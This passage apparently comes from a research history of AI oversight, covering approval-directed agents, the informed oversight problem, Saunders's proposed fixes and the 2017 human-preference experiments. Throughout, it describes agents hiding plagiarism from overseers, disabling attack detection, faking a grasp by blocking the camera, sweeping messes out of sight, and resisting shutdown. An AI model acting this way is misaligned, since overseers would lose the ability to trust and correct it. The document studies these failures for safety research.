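The scores also give B a reason to ignore some flaws. If B thinks the overseer will uphold a challenge with probability $p$, it expects to score

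$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

B scores 0 if it lets the proposal pass, so it challenges only if $p$ is above one half. B therefore has no incentive to point out a real flaw that it expects the overseer to dismiss. Better helpers raise $p$ for real flaws, which also makes B more useful. Christiano considered it critical that the overseer use the helpers to identify and weigh possible faults.

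He set a demanding standard for success. If developers can automate a task with a given amount of resources, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it with not much more, in a way the overseer is happy with. For example, if they could train an AI to design a rocket whenever that helped it make more paperclips, they should also be able to get a rocket design without unwelcome side effects.

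### Explicability, efficacy and soundness

Christiano expected the scheme to work only if three hopes held. The first is "explicability", which means that AI systems must be nearly as good at explaining why they want to do something as at choosing what to do. The explanation can take longer than the choice, but it has to be rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones. Christiano called this "a tall order", since it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build one that can explain why a motor command is right at a given moment.

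The overseer must then be able to use the explanations. Under "efficacy", her helpers let her evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. A person working with an AI can trivially match it by repeating its answer, so Christiano required something stronger. The pair must learn to evaluate explanations without any outside signal of who was right, and the overseer's choices must provide all the direction. She hardly needs explanations when she can let the AI do a task and see how well it went. They matter for tasks that take a very long time, that she can't judge even when they are finished, or where a trial run would let the AI interfere with her evaluation.

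The third hope, "soundness", is that A can't learn to propose actions that are useless but immune to criticism, or that corrupt the overseer's judgment or software when she looks at them. Christiano separated attacks the overseer can recover from, such as a lie that B can rebut, from those she can't, such as a threat that makes her approve without consulting B. She can learn from the first kind by running the evaluation and fixing what goes wrong, but she can't use trial and error to learn about failures that are unacceptable even once.

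An earlier version of the scheme included "watchdogs" for this purpose. The overseer would pass anything from A or B through C, a slightly less intelligent filter, before reading it. Christiano dropped the idea when he realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with C, so C's limited intelligence no longer guaranteed anything. He said this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

### Users who can keep up

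*Act based agents* groups approval-directed agents with two other kinds: imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All three follow the user's short-term wishes about how to proceed, and Christiano argued that this makes them robust. An agent needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to realise that its user would not approve of being killed. He thought developers only needed to get the agent's interpretation of the user's wishes approximately right, because under a huge range of interpretations close to the correct one, the agent would still ask what to do and avoid manipulation.

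The drawback is that such agents "only have as much foresight as the user". They behave wisely only if their users are wise and roughly their intellectual peers.

Christiano thought this was realistic for three reasons. Users can get help from other act-based agents, and they can delegate decisions to people they trust, such as Google's engineers. They also only have to come close to the AI's abilities, so it seems fine if a person needs days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. In his picture, people and AI systems become more capable together, and an AI takes an action only if people can understand how it serves their goals. He meant this approach to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than in 2015.

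The peer requirement applies to the overseer's knowledge as well as her intelligence, because a few days of study may not be enough to judge a decision unless she can get the reasons for it from the AI.

### What a maximiser does with a mistaken rating

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, disputed the crater argument in a comment. He accepted that actions near good ones might also be good if the agent picked from a range of actions typical of people. But he argued that an agent searching for the highest-scoring action will leave that range and could find extreme, unforeseen actions with catastrophic results. He mentioned quantilizing as a way to avoid this. Taylor explains that a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions, ranked by chance of success. The difficulty is finding a way to draw those actions so that a random draw should be safe and a random pick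 from the top 1% should still be effective.

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* concedes much of this worry. People ultimately care about good consequences and use approval as a proxy for them, and the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one the overseer misunderstands, one that comes with the most manipulative argument, or one that takes over her computer when she views it. An agent that maximises approval actively looks for such actions.

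He gave four replies. The first was that the overseer rates actions instead of consequences, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. An agent rewarded for an outcome might achieve it in some perverse way anywhere in the world, whereas one rewarded for approval would have to mislead or attack the overseer. This narrows the problem, but Anna would still approve the blue estate if the photographs deceived her.

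Christiano therefore also relied on help during the review. AI systems about as powerful as the agent can point out misunderstandings, raise the best objections, or argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates. This is the efficacy hope again, which fails if the helpers miss the same flaws as the agent or can't get the overseer to recognize them.

The third reply was that slightly weaker AI systems can look for faults in the review process before a powerful agent uses it. This matters most for attacks that would compromise the process immediately and permanently. Checking in advance also avoids the watchdogs' weakness, because the weaker systems work before they see anything the powerful agent has written. But they may not think of an attack that a more powerful agent would find.

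Finally, Christiano repeated his 2014 suggestion of internal approval-direction. He still considered its plausibility the biggest question. He had no credible, concrete scenario in which maximising approval seemed especially problematic, and he thought the four protections might be enough, but he said he would be more comfortable with agents that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

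Another of Christiano's protections is to keep each action too small to contain a whole attack. Issa Rice, who catalogued arguments about these agents in *Possibility of act-based agents*, points out that this depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action.

### Yudkowsky's barrels

Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could predict approval reliably enough. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky worried that a system might model a person as approving of whatever maximises expected utility, with a slightly wrong notion of utility. It might then kill its users because the model rated that action highest. Christiano replied that any human would find this a "comically bad prediction", and that it seemed easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

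The two also argued about a system that mostly predicts a person's instructions instead of asking for them. Christiano claimed that if the person behaves sensibly, the system can fail catastrophically only if it makes an obviously bad prediction or if the version that asks would have failed too. Yudkowsky answered that a prediction can be obviously bad to a human but reasonable to the system. For example, there might be ten barrels that only the human can look into. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again, which appalls the human.

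Yudkowsky added that small errors could accumulate. Suppose a person would say some important thing in only one of every hundred rounds of commands. Predicting silence is reasonable in any single round, but disastrous in all hundred. He expected Christiano to reply that by the last round a good predictor should be almost certain the person would speak. Yudkowsky thought a system with patchy knowledge might still make the mistake, especially if there was no last round and things only got gradually worse.

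Yudkowsky gave the barrels as the reason to keep humans involved. The random reviews do involve the overseer, but any one action has at most a 1% chance of reaching her. If the tenth barrel is a single irreversible action, the system will almost certainly take it without her review. Reviews work better for mistakes that recur, because she can catch one instance and training can prevent the rest.

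In another exchange, Christiano argued that it is an empirical question how well an AI can learn what people would reject, such as plans with huge side effects. Yudkowsky's main concern was whether anyone could answer it before the stakes became too high. A simple system might seem to have learned perfectly what people would reject only because its tests resembled its training.

### Preferences as elicited and on reflection

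In 2019, Wei Dai and Rice pressed Christiano on LessWrong about whose preferences an act-based agent should follow, and at what point in those people's thinking. He said that *Act based agents* is correct if "preferences" means preferences on reflection. He wrote that the difference between preferences-as-elicited and preferences-on-reflection was "the most important thing to disambiguate here". His example was users who want to stay in control but can't tell whether they are. An agent can serve that wish only by going beyond what they currently believe.

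Rice listed six things that "short-term preferences" might mean, including how far ahead the preferences extend, how long the person has reflected, and whether the agent considers the next action or a larger goal. Christiano replied that he meant preferences about the near future and the next action, with no limit on how long the person had reflected. Someone objected that such an agent would feed people sweets, since they like the taste and refuse only because of their long-term health. Christiano answered that people rank near-term events partly by their consequences, so the agent should take people's health into account.

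He also separated the definition from the method. He said it was a hypothesis that a person with AI help can express their preferences on reflection. The 2015 review procedure depends on this hypothesis because it gets its scores by asking reviewers for them. He acknowledged that any particular process of reflection could fail, for instance by producing a selfish person whose values opposed those of the original person.

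Several points remained unclear. Rice observed that people often change their minds when they reflect, so an agent that follows their considered judgment may well leave them unhappy now. Wei Dai raised the case of a user who tries to shut down an AI that believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. The AI might resist, which MIRI's definition of corrigibility rules out. Christiano replied that it might be safer to always enforce corrigibility, even where people would reject it on reflection. This shifted his emphasis from 2015, when he had expected ordinary approval to resolve the issue.

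Wei Dai was also unsure whether the overseer has to understand an action or only evaluate it. An overseer could follow a procedure with AI helpers and get a score for an action without ever understanding the reasons for it. *Act based agents* rules out actions that people can't understand, while *Concrete approval-directed agents* seemed to Wei Dai to require only evaluation. If evaluation is enough, a rating could be accurate even if the person giving it was not informed in the ordinary sense. Wei Dai also asked whether the imagined judge was the user, an overseer deciding what the user would want, or a metaphor for some process that might not be recognisably human.

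## The 2016 informed oversight problem: when the agent knows more about its own output

In 2015, Christiano asked for an overseer who knows everything the agent knows. In two blog posts from early 2016, he examined whether it would be enough for the overseer to be smarter than the agent. The difficulty comes from how real agents find their actions.

### When a better-informed overseer is enough

*Adequate oversight*, from February 2016, concerns an overseer who supervises a less capable agent. Suppose both are ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs, update perfectly on evidence, and immediately see everything it implies. The overseer has all the agent's evidence and perhaps more, and she rates each action by her best estimate of its value.

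As in the diamond example, the agent can't predict what her extra evidence shows, so it averages over the possibilities. If $I$ is the agent's evidence, $e$ is what the overseer may have learned in addition, $R(a)$ is her rating of action $a$ and $U(a)$ is the action's real value, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid I]=\sum_e P(e\mid I)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid I,e]=\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid I]$$

The middle expression averages the overseer's estimates across the cases, weighting each by how likely the agent thinks that case is. By the rules of probability, this average equals the agent's own estimate. The action with the highest expected rating is therefore also the one the agent's evidence favours, and the agent gains nothing by trying to impress the overseer.

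Suppose Anna's agent has narrowed its search to a grey hatchback and a green saloon, and its evidence makes it 60% likely that the hatchback is the more reliable car. Anna has seen the same evidence, and a mechanic has also inspected both cars for her. As far as the agent can tell, it is equally likely that the inspection raised the hatchback's chances to 90% or lowered them to 30%. If Anna rates each car by the probability that it is the better one, the agent expects these ratings:

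$$\text{hatchback: } 0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.3=0.6$$

$$\text{saloon: } 0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.7=0.4$$

The agent proposes the hatchback. Half the time Anna would have preferred the saloon, but the agent had no means of knowing when.

The assumption of shared starting beliefs is necessary. If Anna irrationally disliked hatchbacks and rated each one 0.3 lower as a result, the agent would expect 0.3 for the hatchback and 0.4 for the saloon, and would propose the saloon even though its own evidence favoured the hatchback. In *Informed oversight* (2016), Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher writing as jessicat, put the condition more generally. The overseer can make many mistakes, but its rating must be an "efficient" estimate of an action's value relative to the agent, which means that the agent can't predict in which direction the rating will be wrong.

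### Why search breaks the argument

Real reasoners have to search for what their evidence implies, and a long search can turn up an overseer's rare mistakes. A careful overseer who is smarter than the agent is still vulnerable to this, as was Hugh, the careless overseer of 2014.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 candidates is a bad action that the overseer badly overrates, so that it scores above all the good ones. If someone tested her on actions picked at random, she would seem an excellent judge. But an agent that searches through 1,000 random candidates finds at least one such action with probability

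$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

If the overseer makes this mistake only once in 10,000 actions, the figure falls to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if the agent searches through 10,000 actions. To keep the figure from rising, her error rate has to fall in proportion to the number of actions the agent searches.

The derivation for ideal reasoners no longer applies because the agent and the overseer can hold the same documents without having done the same calculations. As jessicat put it, the agent may think thoughts while choosing its output that the overseer never has. For example, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, then submits only some of the entries. The overseer wants to reward entries that belong to a full solution. The agent knows that its entries do, because it has solved the whole puzzle. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, perhaps faster than the agent,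 but most of her solutions will differ from the agent's and so won't tell her whether its entries can be completed.

### The library

In *The informed oversight problem* (March 2016), Christiano posed this difficulty as a research question. An agent A receives an input $x$ and produces an output $y$. A smarter overseer, B, looks at both and assigns a reward. (In the 2015 review procedure, B was the learner that challenged proposals.) The function $U(x,y)$ measures how good the output really is. Training searches for a version of A that earns high rewards, and the problem is to modify the procedure so that this version also maximises $U$ "to the best of A's ability". A may still produce poor work through lack of skill, but it shouldn't produce work that it has the information to recognise as bad.

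Christiano's main example was plagiarism. The agent, A, has to write an original critical analysis of some topic and can draw on a large library. A could copy a book and change the wording after reading only that book, but the overseer, B, would have to compare the essay with every book in the library to be sure it was original. B may be the better critic and writer, but it has time to check only a small fraction of the books. If the library holds a million books and B checks ten at random, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the source of a copied essay.

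A lightly reworded copy of a good book may well earn a higher rating than anything A could write itself, so training reinforces copying. Thinking longer about the essay wouldn't help B, because B would change its verdict only if it learned the title of the source. In 2014 Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully under a superficial overseer, but here B is attentive and still rewards the wrong behaviour.

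He also gave a toy model that replaces the library with an oracle, a black box that answers each possible query with a fixed but unpredictable string. An output is bad if it is one of the oracle's answers. A can cheat by making a single query and submitting the answer, and B can prove this only by finding the query that produced it. There are about a million possible 20-bit queries and about a trillion possible 40-bit queries. Because the strings follow no pattern, B's greater intelligence gives it no advantage beyond the number of queries it can make. A version by jessicat uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An overseer faces the same kind of difficulty with outputs that may contain hidden messages.

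Christiano thought this problem was probably a deal-breaker for his concrete approval-directed agents of 2015. Training can teach the agent to avoid bad proposals only if the overseer gives them low scores when she reviews them. Her AI helpers are about as capable as the agent, but they would have to check a million books to detect plagiarism in an essay that the agent produced by reading one. When they find nothing wrong, the overseer gives the plagiarised essay a high score and the agent learns to plagiarise. Reviewing a larger share of the agent's actions would only make it learn this faster.

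One response is to let B see how A arrived at its output. Christiano pointed out that this is sometimes straightforward. If A consulted the book while writing, B only needs a record of what A looked at. But A may have memorised the book during training, in which case the text is spread across a neural network's parameters and A doesn't consult the book while writing. B would then have to understand A's internal workings in some detail, and jessicat hoped for a more general solution that assumed little about those workings.

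### Asking the agent to show its work

B can ask A for an explanation instead of inspecting A from outside. A submits its output with supporting material, and B reads both before rating the output.

If B's rating is the whole reward, A will provide whatever raises it. That is enough for the Sudoku puzzle, since A can provide the completed grid and B can check it in a minute. But if A has plagiarized its output, it has no reason to name the source. A comment preserved with Arbital's *Informed oversight* distinguishes cases where there is a short proof that an output is good from cases where there is only a proof that it is bad. Most realistic tasks will have arguments on both sides, and the commenter thought the hard part was drawing out the negative ones.

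A natural fix is to pay A for being informative. Its reward becomes

$$\text{approval}+\lambda\times\text{informativeness}$$

where informativeness measures how much B learns from the explanation and the designers choose the weight $\lambda$. Suppose A can write an original essay or a derivative one. B approves of the original at 0.7, and A's account of how it wrote the essay has an informativeness of 0.2, since there is little to reveal. B approves of the derivative essay at 0.9 if A hides the source and at 0.3 if A names it, but naming it has an informativeness of 0.9. A's reward then depends on $\lambda$ as follows:

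| $\lambda$ | Original essay | Derivative, source hidden | Derivative, source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | **0.90** | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | **0.90** | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.90 | **1.02** |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | **1.65** |

No value of $\lambda$ makes the original essay the best choice. It beats the hidden copy only if $0.7+0.2\lambda>0.9$, which requires $\lambda$ to be greater than 1, and it beats the confessed copy only if $0.7+0.2\lambda>0.3+0.9\lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ to be less than about 0.57. A therefore plagiarises and hides it when $\lambda$ is below two thirds, and above that it plagiarises to earn the reward for confessing.

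If the account of the original essay had an informativeness of 0.5 instead, any $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 1 would work. But to choose $\lambda$, the designers would have to know the scores in advance, including those for kinds of cheating they had not thought of. The Arbital comment describes the general fault, which is that an agent that chooses the action and also earns reward for information will choose actions that are rich in information.

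### MIRI's version of the problem

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues soon made informed oversight one of eight topics in MIRI's research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They introduced approval-directed agents through the objective "do what a trusted human would have approved of, given time to consider", which they thought might be fairly easy to formalise without many harmful side effects.

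That wording requires considered approval but doesn't mention evidence. The training method they suggested requires even less, since the learner infers what a person approves of from that person's actual ratings of its actions. Their precedent was TAMER, a 2009 system in which a learner pursues a trainer's short-term approval. One of their key assumptions about when such a method would work with highly capable systems on complex tasks is that a smarter agent, given time to deliberate, can adequately oversee a simpler one.

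Their counterexample is a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human novels. Even if it were less intelligent than a person by many measures, it could take an existing novel and rewrite it by some simple scheme. A text search wouldn't find the original, although a reader with the two books side by side would recognise the copy. They concluded that a clever overseer isn't enough when a bad action is easier to carry out than to detect.

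Taylor and colleagues distinguished this from scalable oversight, which they described as the problem of supervising AI systems when human feedback is expensive. Suppose a specialist needs a full day to judge one treatment plan, so a hospital can afford only fifty ratings. Each rating may be correct, and the problem is to train the system well with so few. In the novel example, a rating might cost very little, but the overseer will praise a well-disguised copy each time one appears, so more ratings would further reinforce copying. Informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and may be deceptive, whether or not feedback is scarce.

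They took up Christiano's suggestion that a system should output both an action and a report to help the overseer evaluate it. For a novel, the report might list the works it borrows from. They wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even when this lowers the action's score. In the essay example, full disclosure would solve the problem, because the derivative essay would always come with its source and earn 0.3, while the original would earn 0.7, so A would write the original. They considered it an open question how to train one system both to seek approval for the action given the reporting rule and to be as informative as possible given the action.

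It was also unclear what form the report should take. A list of sources exposes plagiarism, but the system might commit another offence that the designers never considered and that the list would not reveal. An unrestricted report could cover anything, but the system would need an incentive to include the right things.

Existing work on making AI systems more transparent offered partial help. In one 2006 experiment that the agenda describes, a learner trained faster when its trainer could see which actions it was about to consider. Other researchers got mixed results when they added similar techniques to TAMER. Taylor and colleagues judged that nobody had yet addressed systems capable enough to manipulate their supervisors, and that researchers didn't know what kind of guarantee to look for. For all eight topics, they ruled out solutions that depend on the system failing to discover some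 fact. The problem would therefore not count as solved if the system avoided plagiarism only because it hadn't realised how little B can check.

### Paying for each confession once

William Saunders tried to repair the scheme of approval plus informativeness in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, which he posted on LessWrong in May 2017 as William_S. In the original version, naming the source lowers B's rating of the essay. Saunders proposed that B rate the essay before reading its explanation, using only what it has learned from earlier explanations. B then rewards the explanation separately, and only for new information.

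With the earlier scores and $\lambda=0.5$, the first derivative essay earns 0.9 for approval and another 0.45 if A names its source. The total of 1.35 beats both the 0.9 for hiding the source and the 0.8 for writing an original essay, so A copies and discloses the source. The next time, B recognises the trick, rates the derivative essay 0.3 and gives no reward for disclosing the trick again, whereas an original essay still earns at least 0.7. A has no reason to keep a trick secret for later use, because each essay is a separate episode and A tries to maximise only the reward for that episode.

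The repair works only if B learns something general from each explanation A gives. If A reveals only that it copied a certain book, it can copy a different one next time, and with a library of a million books it could repeat this many times. Saunders therefore required explanations to cover a whole class of actions. B might then watch more closely for that class, or learn to look for signs of it in a record of A's computation.

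He listed several further difficulties. Training becomes harder, because A earns a high reward for each type of explanation only once. A may also be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it well enough for B to understand, and nobody could detect the deception until then. Some deceptions may never have an explanation that generalises, and the proposal does nothing about those.

### Rare checks and enormous penalties

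Saunders's second attempt, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, left A's explanations aside and relied on deterrence. B needs a check that has some probability, however small, of catching a forbidden action. When the check catches one, B imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Saunders quoted Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow more severe as it becomes less certain.

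In the library, B could compare each essay with ten books picked at random from the million. If the essay is a copy, the probability $p$ of catching it is 1 in 100,000, so B sets the penalty at 100,000. A plagiarised essay that otherwise earns 0.9 then has an expected reward of

$$(1-p)\times 0.9-p\times\frac{1}{p}\approx 0.9-1=-0.1$$

An original essay earns 0.7, so an agent that understands the rules writes its own. The same method works in the oracle model, where B tries a random query and imposes the penalty if the reply matches A's output.

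This avoids the need for B to know what A knows. B relies on A's own knowledge to deter it, because an agent that knows it has copied also knows what it risks. But A has to represent the rules correctly, as Saunders acknowledged, and it is unlikely to learn to do so from experience. After 10,000 plagiarised essays, there is still about a 90% chance that B has never caught one, so a system that learned only from the rewards it received would probably conclude that plagiarism was safe.

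The penalties also distort the behaviour of an honest agent that is unsure whether it has broken a rule. Saunders imagined A choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and an essay on an obscure blog post. A might accidentally repeat several of the many people who have written about Shakespeare, so it picks the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. A also has some incentive to prefer actions whose faults would be hard to detect. B could correct for this if it knew the chance of detection for each action and scaled the penalty to match. Saunders called that assumption unrealistic, but showed that a cautious estimate, set below the true chance, would keep the deterrent and remove part of the distortion.

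It is less clear what B should check at random for deception other than plagiarism. The method needs a set of hints that is certain to include at least one that would expose any given deception. For plagiarism, the small collections of books form such a set. For deception in general, Saunders suggested places in A's memory, or every possible piece of written advice up to some length. Most of that advice would be gibberish, which B could ignore, but some of it might mislead B into believing that a safe action was forbidden.

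### Whether the overseer could simply refuse

Christiano noted that by the end of 2016 informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem. Wei Dai later told him he had never really understood the motivation for the problem, because he couldn't see why it mattered whether an AI could create original art.

Christiano replied with a higher-stakes example. The owner of a computer system wants an AI to protect it and rewards the AI whenever there seems to have been no attack. The AI searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that nothing happened, such as disabling the means of detecting attacks. The owner might see every bit that the AI sends across the network and still not recognise what it is doing, so access to the same data wouldn't make the owner as well informed as the AI.

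Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. He had taken this to be the rule in 2014, when Hugh approved only of actions whose good consequences he could foresee. Christiano objected mainly that an agent under this rule could never take an action that works well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so developers who were less strict would have more capable systems. He also thought the rule lacked a clear boundary, because every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that she doesn't.

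Refusal is still useful despite this drawback because it keeps the agent within the limit that Christiano accepted in 2014. To be informed enough for that, an overseer doesn't need to know everything the agent learned in training. She runs into trouble when she approves of an unfamiliar kind of action because similar ones have turned out well, since the agent may know why this one only appears to have worked. Christiano thought that judging actions by how similar ones turned out was too important to leave out, but he conceded that it could bring the danger back even for approval-directed agents.

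Wei Dai also wondered how the agent would come to know more than its overseer. Christiano answered that the agent absorbs regularities as it is trained on a great deal of data. Wei Dai suggested giving the overseer the same data. Christiano agreed that this was a reason to think the problem might be solvable, but there was no guarantee that the overseer would learn the same things from it.

He later stated the requirement more formally in *Towards formalizing universality*, which defines "ascription universality". The term is meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Roughly, one would adopt the system's answer to any question even after hearing what the simpler computation "believes". If an overseer has this property relative to the agent, a version of the February 2016 argument applies again. When the overseer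 expects one action to be better than another, nothing the agent knows is a reason to disagree.

Christiano wrote that the safety of iterated amplification, the training scheme he developed after approval-directed agents, largely depended on this property. In that scheme, the property must hold for an idealised tree of people who divide a question into smaller ones and pass them down. So the requirement that the overseer know what the agent knows remained central to his work even after informed oversight was no longer his main worry.

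Wei Dai feared that meeting the informed oversight requirement would mean reverse-engineering every AI system, which would be too slow to compete with ordinary training. Christiano thought the task was narrower, because the overseer only has to learn what facts the system "knows", not understand everything it does. He gave the example of linear regression, a method of fitting a straight line to data. A computer fits the line far more easily than a person could build the same model by hand, but he thought the result probably contains no knowledge that the person lacks.

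## Learning from quick comparisons: the 2017 experiments and the reward modeling agenda

In June 2016, a few months after he posed the informed oversight problem, Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which brought the overseer's judgment to the attention of machine learning researchers. The paper described five research problems about accidents with AI systems, including scalable oversight, and illustrated each with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

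### A few hours of looking, at a price

The robot's real objective in that section is how happy the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail". This is approval given after careful consideration, and Christiano had given Hugh, the overseer in his 2014 proposal, about the same amount of time. But nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so Amodei and colleagues expected training to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. They warned that relying on such signals makes reward hacking worse. A robot that sweeps a mess under the rug does well on both, and the user would find the mess only by inspecting the office in detail.

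Their main suggestion drew heavily on an essay from Christiano's blog. The agent sees its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes, although the designers care about its performance in all of them. It has to learn which easily observed signals predict the true reward, and when they stop doing so. Suppose the robot cleans the office 1,000 times and the user inspects 20 of the results for three hours each. The inspections take 60 hours instead of 3,000. If the user sometimes finds a mess under the rug when the floor looks clean, the robot can learn not to rely on visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues thought this might encourage openness, because the robot would have an incentive to make the user's quick reactions predict the inspection results accurately.

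The scheme assumes that an overseer who puts in enough effort can get the true verdict. Amodei and colleagues classed scalable oversight with cases where the designer has a way to evaluate the correct objective but can't use it often. In the informed oversight problem, even a careful evaluation can be wrong. One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. If it has thrown away a phone and emptied the bin, the user could inspect the clean office for three hours without finding out. She would have to ask whether anyone had lost something, which the paper suggests as an occasional check.

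"Scalable oversight" later took on a wider meaning. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with raising the question of how to oversee systems more capable than their evaluators, although that paper had presented the problem as the expense of oversight.

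### Comparing two clips

A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how much an agent could learn from quick judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, declared a tie, or answered "can't tell". A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. As the agent trained, people kept judging clips of its latest behaviour.

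The reward model scores every step of a clip and adds up the scores. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. This is the formula that developers later used for language models, with a sum over steps in place of a single score per response. An Atari clip has 25 steps. If the predicted reward averages 0.10 per step in one clip and 0.04 in the other, the totals are 2.5 and 1.0, and the model expects people to prefer the first clip about 82% of the time.

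Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 82% to about 79%. The adjustment allows for slips of attention, but it makes a shared mistake slightly worse. If 90 out of 100 answers favour a behaviour that only looks good, the plain formula puts its total about 2.2 above its rival's. The adjustment widens the gap to about 2.8, because random answering would account for roughly half of the ten dissenting answers.

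The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer. Anna's glance at the blue estate took longer, at twenty seconds. The human raters made 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. If each judgment had taken three hours, in line with the "few hours" of 2014, the 5,500 Atari comparisons would have required 16,500 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The researchers estimated that one Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 in computing. At three hours per judgment, the labour would have cost roughly $120,000.

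The contractors' instructions explained what counted as good behaviour in each task. They were to judge the hopping robot first by its centre's movement to the right, using height to break ties. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They then had to choose the clip in which "better things happen", considering only events they saw in the clips. They had to ignore how the agent had got there, even if it had more lives left or had reached a later level.

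Hours of thought would have added little to most of these judgments, since a rater can see in a moment whether a spaceship gets shot. Elicited approval was therefore close to considered approval, and usually to informed approval as well. Q\*bert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, was a less clear case. The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. Efficiency largely determined how much context raters got. The researchers had found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. They tried to use the shortest clips for which viewing time was still proportional to length, because people spent much of their time on shorter ones working out what was happening.

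The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. The researchers also removed this penalty from the score they used to measure success, because raters couldn't see torque. This was fair for comparing training methods, since no rater could have taught the agent to avoid large torques. But the published scores would not have revealed whether a robot that satisfied raters was straining its joints.

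The method worked well on that measure. With 700 human judgments per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true score. Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed, though agents learned a good deal on most of them. The researchers also trained one robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. They spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the same trick, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

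People had to keep giving new judgments during training. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Continued feedback can correct such faults only if the person watching notices them.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's 2017 blog post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a fault of this kind. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which tricked the evaluators into thinking it was holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

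The evaluators in this case needed better evidence, but they didn't need to understand why the agent moved as it did. That made the failure easier to fix than plagiarism from a library of a million books. Someone first had to notice that the hand was empty, which is fairly easy in a simulation because a researcher can look from another angle. A similar check on a legal opinion might require a second lawyer.

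OpenAI concluded that the algorithm was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct", so someone with a poor grasp of the task might give less helpful feedback. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Dario Amodei of OpenAI suggested richer kinds of feedback, such as language, or pointing to the parts of the screen that show good behaviour. These would let the evaluator convey more information in less time. They would not have helped the people watching the robot hand, who sincerely reported something false.

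### Judging outcomes instead of actions

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned the method into a research agenda for getting agents to behave as their users intend. Jan Leike and several of his DeepMind co-authors had also worked on the 2017 experiments. Leike and his colleagues stressed that success was not guaranteed and that the agenda was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

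The agenda assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. A yes-or-no question is an exception, because judging the answer can be as hard as giving it. Leike and colleagues replied that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to write.

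The 2014 proposal had the overseer rate actions. Leike and colleagues considered methods of that type, in which an agent seeks immediate approval for each step, and objected that the user then has to work out which steps lead to good results, which limits how inventive the agent can be. They wanted solutions like a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favour. An agent rewarded for outcomes can find such a move even if no overseer would have approved of it in advance. But the user no longer rejects an action when she can't see why it should work, so her safety depends on recognising a bad outcome.

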